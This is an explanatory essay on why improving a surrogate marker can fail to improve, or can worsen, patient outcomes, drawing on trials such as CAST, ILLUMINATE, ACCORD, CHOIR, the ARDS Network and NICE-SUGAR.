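By the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, had a high risk of sudden death. Weak hearts did not fully explain the link, because the extra beats predicted death independently of how much blood the heart pumped with each beat, as Maloney pointed out in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989). Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. Mike Lauer, an official at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls in the agency's *Be Skeptical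 About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because they thought the drugs obviously worked.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway. It enrolled survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomization, each patient tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to either that drug or a placebo. This design favored the drugs because it left out everyone whose marker had not improved.

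After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989.

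They continued with moricizine in patients with weaker hearts, but ended that trial early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

Patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats resisted the drugs, after adjustment for other differences between them. This is probably because healthier hearts respond more easily to the drugs. A doctor who compared these two sets of patients without a placebo group would have concluded that suppression saves lives.

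CAST showed that the drugs killed people, but it did not show that the extra beats were harmless. Suppressing them might have saved a few patients while the drugs killed more by other routes. That is less likely because none of the three drugs that suppressed the beats improved survival. Maloney noted that beta blockers, another kind of heart drug, did improve survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. The beats were therefore probably a sign of danger and not much of a cause. The result applies to people who have had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

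### HDL cholesterol

HDL particles pick up cholesterol from tissues and carry it towards the liver, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. Drug companies therefore developed CETP inhibitors, which block the protein and raise HDL cholesterol.

Torcetrapib was the first to reach a large trial, ILLUMINATE. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 people a statin and half of them torcetrapib as well. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. Healio (2011) reported that triglycerides and blood glucose had improved too, although the glucose result came from a later analysis and may have been chance. But the hazard ratio for death was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19), and for major cardiovascular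 events it was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44). The investigators stopped the trial after a median of 550 days, although they had planned for it to last about four and a half years. A doctor who looked only at the four laboratory results would have wanted to prescribe the drug widely.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. These side effects were the obvious explanations for the drug's harm. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that 1.5% of patients whose pressure rose little or not at all died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose more. Blood pressure could still be a cause, because this comparison groups patients by something that happened after randomization, and a failing heart may be too weak to raise the pressure. Deaths from noncardiovascular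 causes also doubled, from 20 to 40, which blood pressure does not easily explain. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

Later drugs in the class lacked torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, so they were a cleaner test of HDL. Dalcetrapib was the most informative, because it raised HDL by about 30% and hardly changed LDL. Patients tolerated it well, but *Lipoprotein(a) in Cardiovascular Diseases and Emerging Therapeutic Strategies* reports that it did not reduce major cardiovascular events. Evacetrapib had larger effects on blood lipids but did not reduce these events either. Anacetrapib reduced them modestly, and *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes the benefit to a fall in non-HDL cholesterol. Its development ended because it builds up in body fat, according to *Lipid management in type 2 diabetes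 and non-HDL-cholesterol*. The PREVAIL trial is testing obicetrapib, a newer drug that lowers LDL much more.

Laboratory tests reviewed in *Funcionalidade da HDL, Inibidores de CETP e Treinamento Físico* generally found that HDL from treated people took up cholesterol from cells at least as well as before. This weakens one possible defence of HDL, that the drugs produced particles that did not work properly. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* suggests instead that HDL cholesterol rises so much on these drugs because the liver is not removing it. If so, a high reading would mean that cholesterol was leaving the blood more slowly, the opposite of what doctors had hoped.

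Genetic studies offered another test, called Mendelian randomization. People inherit gene variants from their parents more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that changes a marker is a little like running a randomized trial that starts at conception. The method works only if the variant affects the disease solely through the marker. People with variants that reduce CETP have fewer cardiovascular events, and *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control* links this directly to their lower LDL. Together with the dalcetrapib result, this is fairly strong evidence that the HDL level is mostly a sign of good health and that raising it does not protect the heart.

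Even good genetic evidence that a marker causes disease does not guarantee that a drug that lowers it will help. Such evidence suggests that lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, is a cause of heart disease. In November 2026, investigators reported that the drug pelacarsen had lowered it by 78% in more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug did not change the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death. Kausik Ray of Imperial College London told Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that lipoprotein(a) is still a cause, and suggested that the drug might need more time, or patients who start with higher levels or whose other risks are less well controlled. That may be right, since genes act over a lifetime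 and a drug acts for a few years, but people could defend almost any marker in this way after a failed trial.

The evidence for LDL is much better. Ray counts five biological pathways through which lowering LDL has reduced cardiovascular events, by about 22% for every 38 mg/dL drop. A single drug might reduce events by some other route, but it would be a strange coincidence if drugs that work in five different ways all reduced them in proportion to the fall in LDL.

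### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call what happened with torcetrapib the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse.

In their usual form, Prentice's criteria for a valid surrogate require that:

- the treatment changes the surrogate;
- the treatment changes the outcome;
- the surrogate predicts the outcome;
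- among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

In symbols, the last requirement is P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), where T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. HDL in the torcetrapib trial meets the other three requirements but fails this one.

In *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a small model of how the paradox arises. In medical terms, a coin flip decides who gets treated. Half the patients are robust and half are frail, and being robust adds 10 points to both the marker and health. Treatment adds 1 point to the marker and takes 1 point off health. The marker and health also vary randomly.

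| Patients | Average marker | Average health |
|---|---|---|
| Frail, untreated | 0 | 0 |
| Frail, treated | 1 | −1 |
| Robust, untreated | 10 | 10 |
| Robust, treated | 11 | 9 |

Across all patients, the correlation between the marker and health is about 0.94, but nearly all of it comes from the 10-point gap between robust and frail patients. Widening that gap moves the correlation closer to 1 without changing how much harm the treatment does.

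Xu and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues (2007) and Ju and Geng (2010) with conditions that rule the paradox out. For a randomized trial in which a higher marker is better, three conditions are enough:

- For any marker level, the share of patients above it is at least as large with treatment as without it.
- Among patients on the same treatment, those with a higher marker do at least as well, over the whole range.
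- Among patients with the same marker level, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

To prove this, we first raise the untreated group's marker levels to match the treated group's. The average outcome cannot get worse, because higher levels never go with worse outcomes. Then, at each level, we replace the untreated patients with treated ones, which gives us the treated group. The average outcome again cannot get worse, because treated patients do no worse than untreated patients with the same marker level. That last rule fails in the model above, where treated patients are a point less healthy than untreated patients with the same reading.

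These conditions concern every patient's level, not just the average. Suppose 100 patients have an HbA1c of 8%, where the risk of death is 12%. Treatment brings 80 of them to 7%, where the risk is 10%, but 20 overshoot to 5%, where it is 30%. The average HbA1c improves from 8% to 6.6%, while expected deaths rise from 12 to 14. In this invented case, the drug has no other harmful effects, and HbA1c does affect survival. The extra deaths occur because a lower HbA1c stops being better below some level.

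Investigators must record outcomes to check whether treated patients do worse at a given marker level, and a surrogate was supposed to save them that work. Even a surrogate that passes this check with one drug may fail with the next, as HDL's record with CETP inhibitors suggests. Xu and colleagues add that nearly all the published criteria depend on quantities that nobody can estimate from real data.

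### J-shaped curves

Very high blood glucose is dangerous, but it does not follow that an HbA1c of 6% is safer than 7%. To look for the best level, researchers often plot death rates against the levels people happen to have. Many of these plots are J-shaped or U-shaped, with higher death rates at both ends. The level with the lowest death rate is not necessarily the best target for treatment.

Frailty can produce the same shape. Seriously ill people may eat less and lose weight, and their glucose falls. Cancer can lower cholesterol, and a failing heart can lower blood pressure. In each case the illness that kills the patient also causes the low reading, so raising the reading would not help.

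Song, Lee and colleagues followed 9,294 Koreans for a median of almost 16 years in *Association between haemoglobin A1c and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (2022). Among people without known diabetes, those with an HbA1c below 5.0% died at 1.84 times the rate of those between 5.5% and 5.9% (1.35 to 2.51). Few of these people can have been taking glucose-lowering drugs, so overtreatment is an unlikely explanation. Liver disease was more than twice as common in the lowest group. In subgroup analyses, low HbA1c was clearly associated with more deaths only among people with liver disease or below-median red blood cell counts. This suggests that illness caused the extra deaths, though not conclusively, because the curve relating HbA1c to mortality kept its shape when the researchers adjusted for liver disease and anemia, and when they left out deaths in the first two years.

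Heart attack patients with diabetes show a similar pattern. In *J-curve relationship between long term glycemic control and mortality in diabetic patients*, Choi, Choo and colleagues (2021) found the fewest deaths at an average HbA1c of 6.5 to 7.0%, and twice the death rate at 6.5% or below (1.02 to 3.95). They concluded that less strict control would be best for such patients. But only 52% of the patients with the lowest levels were on glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 71% of those above 8%. The low group was also older, and deaths rose at low levels only in people aged 65 or over. Cardiovascular deaths were not clearly more common at low levels. Most of this pattern looks like the effect of frailty, so it is poor evidence about what would happen if doctors used more drugs to lower a healthier patient's HbA1c to 6.5%.

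Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded illnesses, whereas random assignment also accounts for unrecorded ones. In SPRINT, fewer patients died in the group that averaged 121 mm Hg than in the one that averaged 136. For people like them, any J-shaped curve that puts the ideal pressure near 136 is misleading. SPRINT cannot show how low pressure can go before deaths start to rise again, because a trial with two groups compares only two points. Finding the bottom of the curve would take three or more targets, and the pressures patients actually reached would have to be far enough apart to compare.

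### J-DOIT3

A Japanese analysis from October 2026 shows how hard it is to settle the question with patients' achieved levels, even when they come from a randomized trial. The trial, J-DOIT3, assigned 2,542 people with type 2 diabetes to conventional or intensive treatment of glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol together. The HbA1c target was below 6.9% in the conventional group and below 6.2% in the intensive group. Over a median of 8.5 years, there were only 7 severe episodes of low glucose in the intensive group and 4 in the conventional group, which removes one complication that might have distorted the curve in older trials.

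Noda, Ueki and colleagues (2026), in *Search for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality*, pooled the two groups and compared patients by their average HbA1c over time, counting events from the end of the first year. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 55% higher death rate, and the death rate did not rise again at low HbA1c. Patients below 6.5% had the lowest death rate, about 0.28 times that of patients at 8.5% or above (0.11 to 0.74). They suggest that the best target for patients like these could be below 6.5%.

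The randomized comparison neither supports nor refutes this. After the first year, 46 patients died in the intensive group and 40 in the conventional group, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.008. The intensive group averaged 6.8% and all patients together about 7.0%, so the two groups were probably about 0.4 points apart. If the 55% figure were entirely causal, that gap would reduce deaths by about 16%. With so few deaths, the 95% interval around the randomized result runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which includes both a 16% reduction and a substantial increase.

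The 55% may not all be causal. It is about four times the increase per point that earlier observational studies found. People whose glucose stays high despite treatment may also be sicker, or may take their other medicines less reliably. Noda and colleagues make a similar argument about cholesterol. In their data, patients with the lowest LDL tended to die more often, though the difference could be chance. They suggest that undetected cancer had lowered these patients' LDL, which is plausible, since trials such as 4S found that lowering LDL saves lives. But if illness can distort the LDL curve, it can distort the HbA1c curve too, and there is no equally clear trial result to correct it.

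The analysis was also post hoc, planned after the trial. Most participants had no history of cardiovascular disease, and among them the link between HbA1c and death was not statistically significant. The lowest band combines everyone below 6.5%, and only 18% of the intensive group got below 6.2%. Noda and colleagues warn that their results do not guarantee safety at very low levels, which would include the range below 6.0% that ACCORD's doctors targeted.

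## Did patients die of the treatment or of the level it produced?

Patients in ACCORD's strict group had lower glucose than those in the standard group, and they took more drugs to lower it. Either the lower glucose or the additional treatment could have caused the extra deaths. Torcetrapib was a simpler case because every treated patient took the same dose of one drug. ACCORD's doctors adjusted drugs and doses according to each patient's readings, so the amount of treatment depended on how well the patient was responding.

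If low glucose was lethal, deaths should have been most common among the patients with the lowest readings, so the first step is to look at which patients died.

### ACCORD's deaths by the level patients reached

The deaths followed the opposite pattern. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, averaged each patient's HbA1c readings from every fourth month of treatment and compared them with the death rate. In the strict group, each extra percentage point of average HbA1c was associated with a 66% higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.66, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 1.89). In the standard group the increase was 14%, which could easily be due to chance (0.95 to 1.38). The difference between these two increases was very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0007).

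Under the strict target, the risk of death rose steadily as the average went from 6% to 9%, while under the standard target it was lowest between 7% and 8%. The strict group appeared to have excess deaths only where the average stayed above 7%. A patient with an average of 8% was more likely to die under the strict target than under the standard one. In the strict group, patients' running average was 7% or higher at about 40% of visits.

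The same analysis gives a rough version of the two-route formula. Riddle and colleagues estimated that strict treatment raised the death rate by 25% when they left average HbA1c out of their model, and by 82% when they included it. At face value, everything about strict treatment except the glucose level multiplied the death rate by 1.82, and the lower glucose level multiplied it by 1.25/1.82, or about 0.69. That would make HbA1c a good marker and strict treatment a very harmful way to lower it.

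Riddle and colleagues concluded more modestly that low HbA1c was unlikely to be the main cause of the extra deaths. They also warned that they had planned the analysis after treatment began, and that many events after randomization could have influenced its results.

### CHOIR's events by dose

CHOIR, the trial in which kidney patients did worse with a higher hemoglobin target, shows a similar pattern. Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, found that after four months, more patients in the high-target group had missed their target and more were on high doses of epoetin. Missing the target and being on a high dose were each associated with a higher risk of the trial's combined outcome of death, heart attack, stroke and heart failure. Among patients who had reached their assigned target, those with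 the higher target had no detectable extra risk.

After adjustment for other differences between patients, a high epoetin dose was still associated with more events. But the adjusted results did not suggest that the higher target caused harm through the dose, which fits poorly with the idea that epoetin itself was toxic.

Many of the same investigators later made a stronger case against the drug in *Cardiovascular toxicity of epoetin-alfa in patients with chronic kidney disease* (McCullough, Barnhart and colleagues, 2013). They took 1,244 CHOIR patients who had no event in the first four months and divided them into thirds by average weekly dose and into thirds by the hemoglobin they had reached. Patients with a middling hemoglobin on less than 5,164 units a week had the lowest risk. Those on more than 10,095 units had 2.5 to 3.6 times that risk, whatever hemoglobin they had reached, though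 using the lowest-risk group as the comparison makes every other group look worse. In a model that adjusted for hemoglobin and several illnesses, every additional 1,000 units a week went with a 6.7% higher risk, which compounds to nearly double the risk (1.067¹⁰) for an additional 10,000 units.

McCullough and colleagues concluded that the dose, not the hemoglobin, was a principal determinant of these patients' outcomes. That is possible, but the same figures could arise even if the drug were harmless.

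### Sicker patients get more drug

Epoetin works poorly in a patient with chronic inflammation, so her doctor raises the dose. The same inflammation damages her arteries. If she has a heart attack, her records will show that it followed a high dose, even if the epoetin did not contribute to it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity.

The problem remains when comparing patients with the same hemoglobin. If two patients are both at 12 grams per deciliter, but one needs 4,000 units a week and the other 15,000, the second is probably sicker. McCullough and colleagues adjusted for age, earlier heart failure and albumin (a blood protein that falls with inflammation), but these capture only part of what makes a patient resistant to the drug.

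ACCORD's figures have the same weakness. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 patients respond well to glucose-lowering drugs and have a 4% risk of dying during the trial, while the other 400 respond badly and have a 10% risk. Under a standard target nearly everyone ends up at about 7.5%, and 64 die. Under a strict target the good responders reach 6.4% and the others stay at 7.5%. These invented figures show what happens under three different assumptions:

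| What strict treatment does | Deaths among 600 at 6.4% | Deaths among 400 at 7.5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 (4%) | 40 (10%) | 64 |
| Low glucose harms the good responders | 36 (6%) | 40 (10%) | 76 |
| Heavy dosing harms the bad responders | 24 (4%) | 52 (13%) | 76 |

Under every assumption, strictly treated patients with higher HbA1c die more often. They also die more often than standard patients at the same 7.5%, even when strict treatment has no effect. Strictly treated patients at 7.5% are those whose glucose stayed up despite their doctors' efforts, while standard patients at 7.5% are at the level their doctors were aiming for. So Riddle and colleagues' curves can't be used to tell whether the extra deaths came from low glucose or from the drugs.

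Patients in ADVANCE reached a similar glucose level with no extra deaths. This is better evidence against low glucose as the cause, because that comparison does not depend on who responded to treatment.

In an editorial quoted by Kalvaitis, Edward Boyko of the University of Washington proposed studying whether continuing intensive treatment does more harm than good when a patient's glucose does not improve. A trial could test this by randomly assigning half of these patients to a looser target.

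### A trial that randomized the dose

In C.E. DOSE, investigators in Italy tried to remove the confounding by randomly assigning dialysis patients to either 4,000 or 18,000 units of epoetin a week (or the equivalent in darbepoetin). *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia* (Saglimbene, Palmer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the investigators wanted 2,104 patients, enough to detect a 15% reduction in deaths and major cardiovascular events.

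The trial enrolled 656 patients. During recruitment, the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors not to use these drugs to keep hemoglobin above 11, and new guidelines advised more caution. The trial was meant to look beyond markers, but as recruitment slowed, the sponsor replaced the primary outcome of death or a major cardiovascular event with a set of blood tests and the dose itself.

The doses also converged. For safety, the protocol required doctors to change the dose by 25% whenever hemoglobin left the range of 9.5 to 12.5, which in effect made that range a target and drew the two groups together. After a year the low-dose group was taking an average of 8,770 units a week and the high-dose group 10,337, so a more than fourfold difference had shrunk to 18%. Hemoglobin averaged 11.2 in both groups. Only 147 patients were still on their assigned fixed dose at the end.

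The hazard ratio for death with the low dose was 0.98, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.52. The low dose could therefore have prevented about a third of deaths or caused about half as many again. Saglimbene and colleagues suspect that doctors are now too attached to hemoglobin targets for anyone to run such a trial. Even a successful one would not have fully separated the effect of the dose from the effect of the hemoglobin level, because a higher dose also raises hemoglobin. To do that, investigators would have to vary the dose while keeping the level the same.

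### Ventilators

A trial of mechanical ventilation came close to doing that. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), injured lungs fill with fluid and many patients need a machine to breathe for them. A healthy person at rest takes in 6 or 7 milliliters of air per kilogram of body weight with each breath. Doctors used to set the machine to deliver 10 to 15, to keep blood oxygen and carbon dioxide at acceptable levels.

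The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, compared breaths of 12 and 6 milliliters per kilogram in 861 patients. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reported that 39.8% of patients given the larger breaths died, compared with 31.0% of those given the smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 2.4 to 15.3 percentage points.

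The large breaths looked better at first when judged by oxygen. Relias Media's *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volume Reduces ARDS Mortality* notes that the two groups had similar amounts of oxygen in their arteries. But on the first and third days, patients on small breaths needed air richer in oxygen and more pressure to hold their lungs open. A doctor could reasonably have concluded from these readings that large breaths were helping the lungs work.

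*Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, by Wiedemann and Arroliga, two of the trial's investigators, explains how the large breaths probably killed people. Much of the lung is collapsed or filled with fluid, so most of each breath goes into the small part that still works and overstretches it. In animals, this damages the lining of the lung and releases inflammatory molecules that can injure other organs. Only about 16% of ARDS deaths come from respiratory failure itself. Most of the rest come from the failure of other organs, so good oxygen levels would not have prevented them.

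The trial's other results fit this account. Levels of interleukin-6, an inflammatory molecule, fell further in the group given small breaths, and those patients had less kidney failure. The gap in death rates also widened gradually over four weeks, as it would if damage was building up. Collapsed lungs, the most visible injury from a ventilator, were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed this damage.

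This is much stronger evidence of side effects of the treatment than the analyses of ACCORD and CHOIR provide, because the investigators assigned breath size at random and oxygen levels hardly differed between the groups. The separation isn't perfect, because the groups also differed in airway pressure and slightly in carbon dioxide. The investigators also stopped the trial early. Three earlier trials had found no advantage in smaller breaths, but the largest had 120 patients and they compared breaths closer in size.

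In another ARDS trial, the marker, oxygenation, clearly improved but more patients died. The Alveolar Recruitment for ARDS Trial (ART) tested bursts of high pressure to reopen collapsed parts of the lung, followed by a steady pressure adjusted to each patient. *Alveolar Recruitment for ARDS Trial* reports that, in the first 101 patients, oxygenation was better with this strategy within an hour, and the advantage was larger a week later. In the full trial of 1,010 patients, 55.3% died within 28 days with the new strategy and 49.3% with lower pressure, according to EBSCO's summary. Cavalcanti (2017) advises against using the strategy routinely.

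### Severe hypoglycemia in ACCORD

If ACCORD's treatment killed people in a similar way, the best-known candidate is severe hypoglycemia, when glucose falls so low that the patient needs help. It has a plausible mechanism. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* (Ferhatbegović, Bećirović and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which low glucose slowed the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which can set off a fatal rhythm. Low glucose also makes blood more likely to clot, and in people with type 2 diabetes this effect can last up to a week after an episode.

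In the strict group, 16% of patients had at least one episode of hypoglycemia in which they needed someone's help, compared with 5% of the standard group. *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Bonds, Miller and colleagues, 2010) found that these patients died more often than others in the same group. The adjusted hazard ratio for death was 1.41 (1.03 to 1.93) under the strict target and 2.30 (1.46 to 3.65) under the standard one. Together, these results appear to make a strong case that hypoglycemia contributed to deaths in the strict group.

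The case for blaming these episodes gets weaker when the two groups are compared directly. Among patients who never had one, the strict group still died at 1.21 times the rate of the standard group (0.99 to 1.48), almost the same excess as in the whole trial. This may be an underestimate. Strict treatment brought on episodes in more of the vulnerable patients, so the strict-group patients who never had one were probably healthier than their counterparts in the standard group.

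Specialists also reviewed 451 deaths without knowing which group each patient had been in, and judged one to be definitely due to hypoglycemia. Bonds and colleagues estimated that episodes needing medical help could account for 3.4% of deaths in the strict group and 5.4% in the standard group. That is about 9 and 11 deaths, respectively, so these episodes would explain none of the strict group's excess. The estimate for the strict group is imprecise, but even the top of its interval, 12.3%, would be about 31 deaths, fewer than the excess of 57 in this analysis.

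Frailty probably explains much of the link between hypoglycemia and death. Zaccardi, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Severe hypoglycaemia and absolute risk of cause-specific mortality*, followed 74,610 people with type 2 diabetes in Britain, 388 of whom had been hospitalized for hypoglycemia. For a 60-year-old with a past admission, the five-year risk of cardiovascular death was 4.7 percentage points higher than for one without. The risk of death from causes other than cardiovascular disease and cancer, prominently dementia and pneumonia, was 11.1 points higher. Low glucose could plausibly stop the heart, but it is unlikely to cause most pneumonia years later.

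In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, strict control of type 1 diabetes led to two to three times as many severe episodes of low blood sugar, yet patients had fewer cardiovascular events over the long run. Those patients were mostly in their twenties and thirties, though, and a young heart may survive an episode that would kill a 62-year-old with narrowed arteries.

Although recorded severe hypoglycemia does not explain the extra deaths, unrecorded episodes might explain some of them. ACCORD relied on patients' reports and finger-prick readings, and a patient who died alone at night would have left neither. Repeated episodes also dull the warning symptoms, so the patients most exposed to hypoglycemia may be the least likely to notice it. Bonds and colleagues limited their conclusion to hypoglycemia as the trial had measured it, which seems right.

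Hypoglycemia is also relevant to the patients who stayed above 7%. Miller, Bonds and colleagues (2010) found in *The effects of baseline characteristics, glycaemia treatment approach, and glycated haemoglobin concentration* that poorer glucose control was associated with more severe hypoglycemia in both groups. A patient with a high average can still have large swings in both directions, and more insulin may make the low points worse without lowering the average much.

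### Speed, weight and particular drugs

The evidence is mostly against some doctors' suspicion that the strict group's HbA1c fell dangerously fast in the first four months. Riddle and colleagues found no relation between the fall in those months and later deaths. After full adjustment, a larger fall over the first year was associated with fewer deaths. In the strict group, patients whose HbA1c had hardly fallen were at higher risk. Patients who respond well to treatment tend to be healthier, so these findings don't prove that lowering HbA1c fast is safe.

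The two groups died at the same rate for the first two years, but in the third year the strict group's rate was double the other group's. This timing fits slow, cumulative harm better than harm from rapid lowering, which was over by then. However, splitting 460 deaths by year leaves few to compare in each year.

Weight gain looks like a minor contributor to the deaths at most, although about 28% of the strict group gained more than 10 kilograms, twice the share in the standard group. When Riddle and colleagues adjusted for weight change and severe hypoglycemia together, strict treatment still raised the death rate by 25%, compared with 22% in the original analysis. If either had caused most of the harm, the figure should have dropped. The adjustment was crude, since it put everyone who gained more than 5 kilograms in a single category. But weight gain is slow and cumulative, and three and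 a half years is a short time for it to cause deaths.

The drugs are the hardest cause to rule out. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* notes that patients under strict control took more metformin, drugs that stimulate insulin release, and glitazones, the class that includes rosiglitazone. Many took several at once, often with insulin. Doctors chose the drugs and doses, so any analysis by drug has the same confounding as McCullough and colleagues' analysis of epoetin.

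At least one randomized trial, ORIGIN, has compared daily long-acting insulin with standard care. It enrolled 12,537 people with early diabetes or raised glucose, and Ferhatbegović and colleagues report that insulin did not increase the trial's main cardiovascular outcomes. Insulin is therefore not generally toxic to the heart at the doses such people need. ACCORD's patients had more advanced disease, and some of them took large doses on top of three or four other drugs, a combination nobody has tested separately.

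### Newer diabetes drugs

Drugs introduced since ACCORD provide better evidence that the way a doctor lowers glucose matters. Empagliflozin makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. The EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial (2015) gave it or a placebo to about 7,000 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, on top of their usual treatment. Empagliflozin lowered HbA1c by only about 0.3 points more than placebo, but 5.7% of the patients taking it died, compared with 8.3% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.68, interval 0.57 to 0.82).

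Sitagliptin lowers glucose differently, by prolonging the action of gut hormones that stimulate insulin release. In the TECOS trial (2015) of more than 14,000 patients, it also lowered HbA1c by about 0.3 points but had no effect on deaths (1.01, interval 0.90 to 1.14). A doctor who compared the two drugs by HbA1c alone would have rated them about equal.

Glucose probably has little to do with empagliflozin's benefit. A fall of 0.3 points is too small to prevent a third of deaths, even by the most generous observational estimates. In the DAPA-HF trial (2019), the related drug dapagliflozin helped people with heart failure about as much whether or not they had diabetes. Apart from lowering glucose, these drugs have side effects that happen to be good, unlike torcetrapib's.

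None of these trials tested ACCORD's target of an HbA1c below 6%, so they don't show whether patients would live longer if doctors used the newer drugs to reach it.

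## What happened when tight glucose control in intensive care was made safer?

Intensive care doctors have come closer than diabetes doctors to testing a strict glucose target with a safer way of reaching it. Three trials compared nearly the same strict target with a looser one. Fewer patients died under the strict target in a 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, but more died under it in NICE-SUGAR (2009). In TGC-Fast (2023), software guided insulin dosing, and dangerously low glucose readings were rare. About as many patients died under the strict target as under the looser one.

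TGC-Fast helps distinguish between three possible explanations for the extra deaths under tight control in NICE-SUGAR. First, normal glucose may protect very sick people, but insulin sometimes drove their glucose so low that the harm outweighed the protection. A method that avoids the lows should then reduce deaths below the comparison group's level. Second, glucose may matter little within this range, and the treatment may have done the damage. A safer method should then reduce deaths only to the comparison group's level. Third, a normal level may itself be bad for such patients, in which case the extra deaths should remain even with a safer method.

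### Leuven

Serious illness raises blood glucose even in people without diabetes. Doctors long regarded this as a useful response that supplied energy to the nervous and immune systems, according to *Glycemic control in critically ill patients with or without diabetes*. Patients with higher glucose died more often, but perhaps only because they were sicker.

The 2001 paper *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* reports a randomized trial of 1,548 adults on ventilators in one mainly surgical unit. Half got enough insulin to hold their glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, the normal fasting range. The others got insulin only if their glucose rose above 215, and nurses then aimed for 180 to 200. Morning glucose averaged 103 in the strict group and 153 in the other.

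In the hospital, 55 patients (7.2%) died under the strict glucose target and 85 (10.9%) under the loose one, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1*. The strict group also had 46% fewer bloodstream infections and 41% fewer patients who needed dialysis or a similar treatment. Severe hypoglycemia occurred in 39 patients under the strict target and 6 under the loose one. In these trials, severe hypoglycemia means a glucose reading of 40 mg/dL or below, regardless of symptoms, because sedated patients cannot report them.

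The true benefit was probably smaller than these figures, because the investigators stopped the trial before reaching their planned 2,500 patients when the strict group was doing better. Adjusted for their repeated looks at the data, deaths in intensive care were 32% lower, with a 95% interval from 2% to 55%. The benefit was concentrated in patients who stayed more than five days, of whom 10.6% died under the strict target and 20.2% under the loose one. However, fewer strictly treated patients stayed that long (208 against 243), so the long-stay patients in the two groups may have differed in ways other than their treatment.

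Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, in *Outcome benefit of intensive insulin therapy in the critically ill* (2003), tried to separate the effect of insulin from that of the glucose level. Lower glucose was associated with better survival, but a higher insulin dose was not. Long-stay patients with glucose between 110 and 150 mg/dL did worse than those below 110. Confounding by severity of illness weakens this evidence, as it does ACCORD's curves.

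A second Leuven trial gave the same treatment to 1,200 medical patients. It reduced complications but not deaths overall. Many professional organizations nevertheless recommended strict control based on the two Leuven trials, and hospitals adopted it quickly, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Investigators elsewhere stopped two multicenter trials, VISEP and GLUCONTROL, early. In both, strict control had caused more hypoglycemia without reducing deaths.

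### NICE-SUGAR

*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of NICE-SUGAR, which was about four times the size of the first Leuven trial. Forty-two hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, enrolled 6,104 patients whom doctors expected to need at least three days of intensive care. The strict target was 81 to 108 mg/dL. In the comparison group, nurses started insulin if glucose rose above 180 and stopped it if glucose fell below 144. Morning glucose averaged 118 in the strict group and 145 in the comparison group, and the strict group received about three times as much insulin.

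Within 90 days, 829 patients in the strict group (27.5%) and 751 in the other group (24.9%) had died. The odds ratio for death was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), with one extra death for every 38 patients treated under strict control. Severe hypoglycemia occurred in 6.8% of the strict group and 0.5% of the other group.

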